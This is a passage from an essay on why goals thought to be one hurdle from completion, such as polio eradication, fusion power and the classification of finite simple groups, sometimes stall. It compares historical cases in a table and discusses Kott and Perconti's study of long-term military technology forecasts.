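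Even a complete list of simple groups doesn't show every way to combine them into larger groups. Aschbacher considers finding all the combinations too hard except in special cases. Mathematicians mostly work around this problem by reducing a question about all finite groups to one about simple groups.

### Smallpox and polio

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox, which still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A laboratory outbreak followed in Britain in 1978, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. No new problem appeared at the end of the campaign. The virus lived only in people, and nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

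In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, WHO's member states set out to eradicate it by 2000. By that year the campaign had cut cases by 99.8%, to 719 reported cases, but in 2024 the wild virus still paralysed 99 people in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Bar-Hillel's way of measuring the gap in machine translation also works here. Going from 350,000 cases to 719 takes about nine halvings, and going from 719 to one takes another nine and a half. By that measure, less than half the work had been done by 2000.

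Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms. If infections are independent, there is a 37% chance that 200 in a row will paralyse nobody, so the virus can spread for months in a place that seems free of it. Doctors knew about infections without symptoms long before 1988. The oral vaccine is another difficulty, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread where few people are vaccinated and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. In recent years such strains have caused more cases than the wild virus.

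### What people could have known beforehand

| Goal | Supposed last hurdle | What else remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Control (1901) | Lift data, propellers | Reached in 27 months |
| Fusion power | Ignition (2022) | Efficient lasers, rapid firing, cheap targets, tritium | Not reached |
| Complete genome | The 2003 sequence | The repetitive 8% | Reached in 2022, with the Y chromosome in 2023 |
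| Medicine based on the genome | Reading the sequence | Learning what it does | Partly reached |
| Complete physics | More precise measurement | Relativity and quantum theory | Not reached |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A conjecture about elliptic curves (1986) | A gap in the 1993 proof | Reached in 1994 |
| List of finite simple groups | The last open cases (1978) | The quasithin groups | Reached in 2004 |
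| Smallpox eradication | The remaining outbreaks (1967) | Nothing major | Reached by 1980 |
| Polio eradication | The last 0.2% of cases (2000) | Silent spread, vaccine-derived strains | Not reached |

The clearest sign that a hurdle really was the last one was a good argument, made beforehand, that nothing else was needed. Ribet had proved this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Wright had weaker evidence for flight. Machines had lifted themselves and gliders had carried people, but nobody had put everything together. In fusion and medicine, experts could have named several large problems that would remain even if the hurdle were cleared.

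Success on a smaller scale was less informative. Health workers had cleared whole continents of smallpox before 1967, but they had also cleared the Americas of polio by the early 1990s. The important difference between the diseases was how easily people could see the remaining infections. A similar difference helps explain the two proofs, because referees examined Wiles's argument closely, while few people had read the quasithin manuscript. Self-driving cars resemble polio, because a successful demonstration didn't show how many rare situations the cars still couldn't handle.

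Neither sign would have helped Michelson much. Nobody could list what a complete physics required, and the discrepancies that led to new laws looked like those that didn't. Flight doesn't fit perfectly either, because nobody noticed the error in the lift tables until the Wright brothers built large gliders. Features that match nine outcomes are also easy to find when the outcomes are already known.

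Studies of technology forecasts use larger samples and are less affected by which stories people retell. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about technology in 2020. Ten US Army scientists scored each from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true. A technology counted if developers had built and qualified it, put it on sale or brought it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

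Kott and Perconti summarise an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found a similar difference. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. The study's author suggested that forecasters could extend the trend in computers because it was already steady in 1967. This fits the idea that people predict steady work better than new ideas. The difficulties with fusion and polio were also largely physical.

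The overall success rates depend heavily on the scoring. Another study that Kott and Perconti cite found that only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. In that study, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have to come true between about 2013 and 2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail by that standard but succeed by Kott and Perconti's.

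Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they consider a serious limitation. Physicists in 1900 would have scored well on a test that covered only the discoveries they expected. None of these studies checked whether the step that people called the last one was in fact the last. To test that, researchers could collect such claims from old project proposals and have judges who didn't know the outcomes rate how visible the remaining work was.
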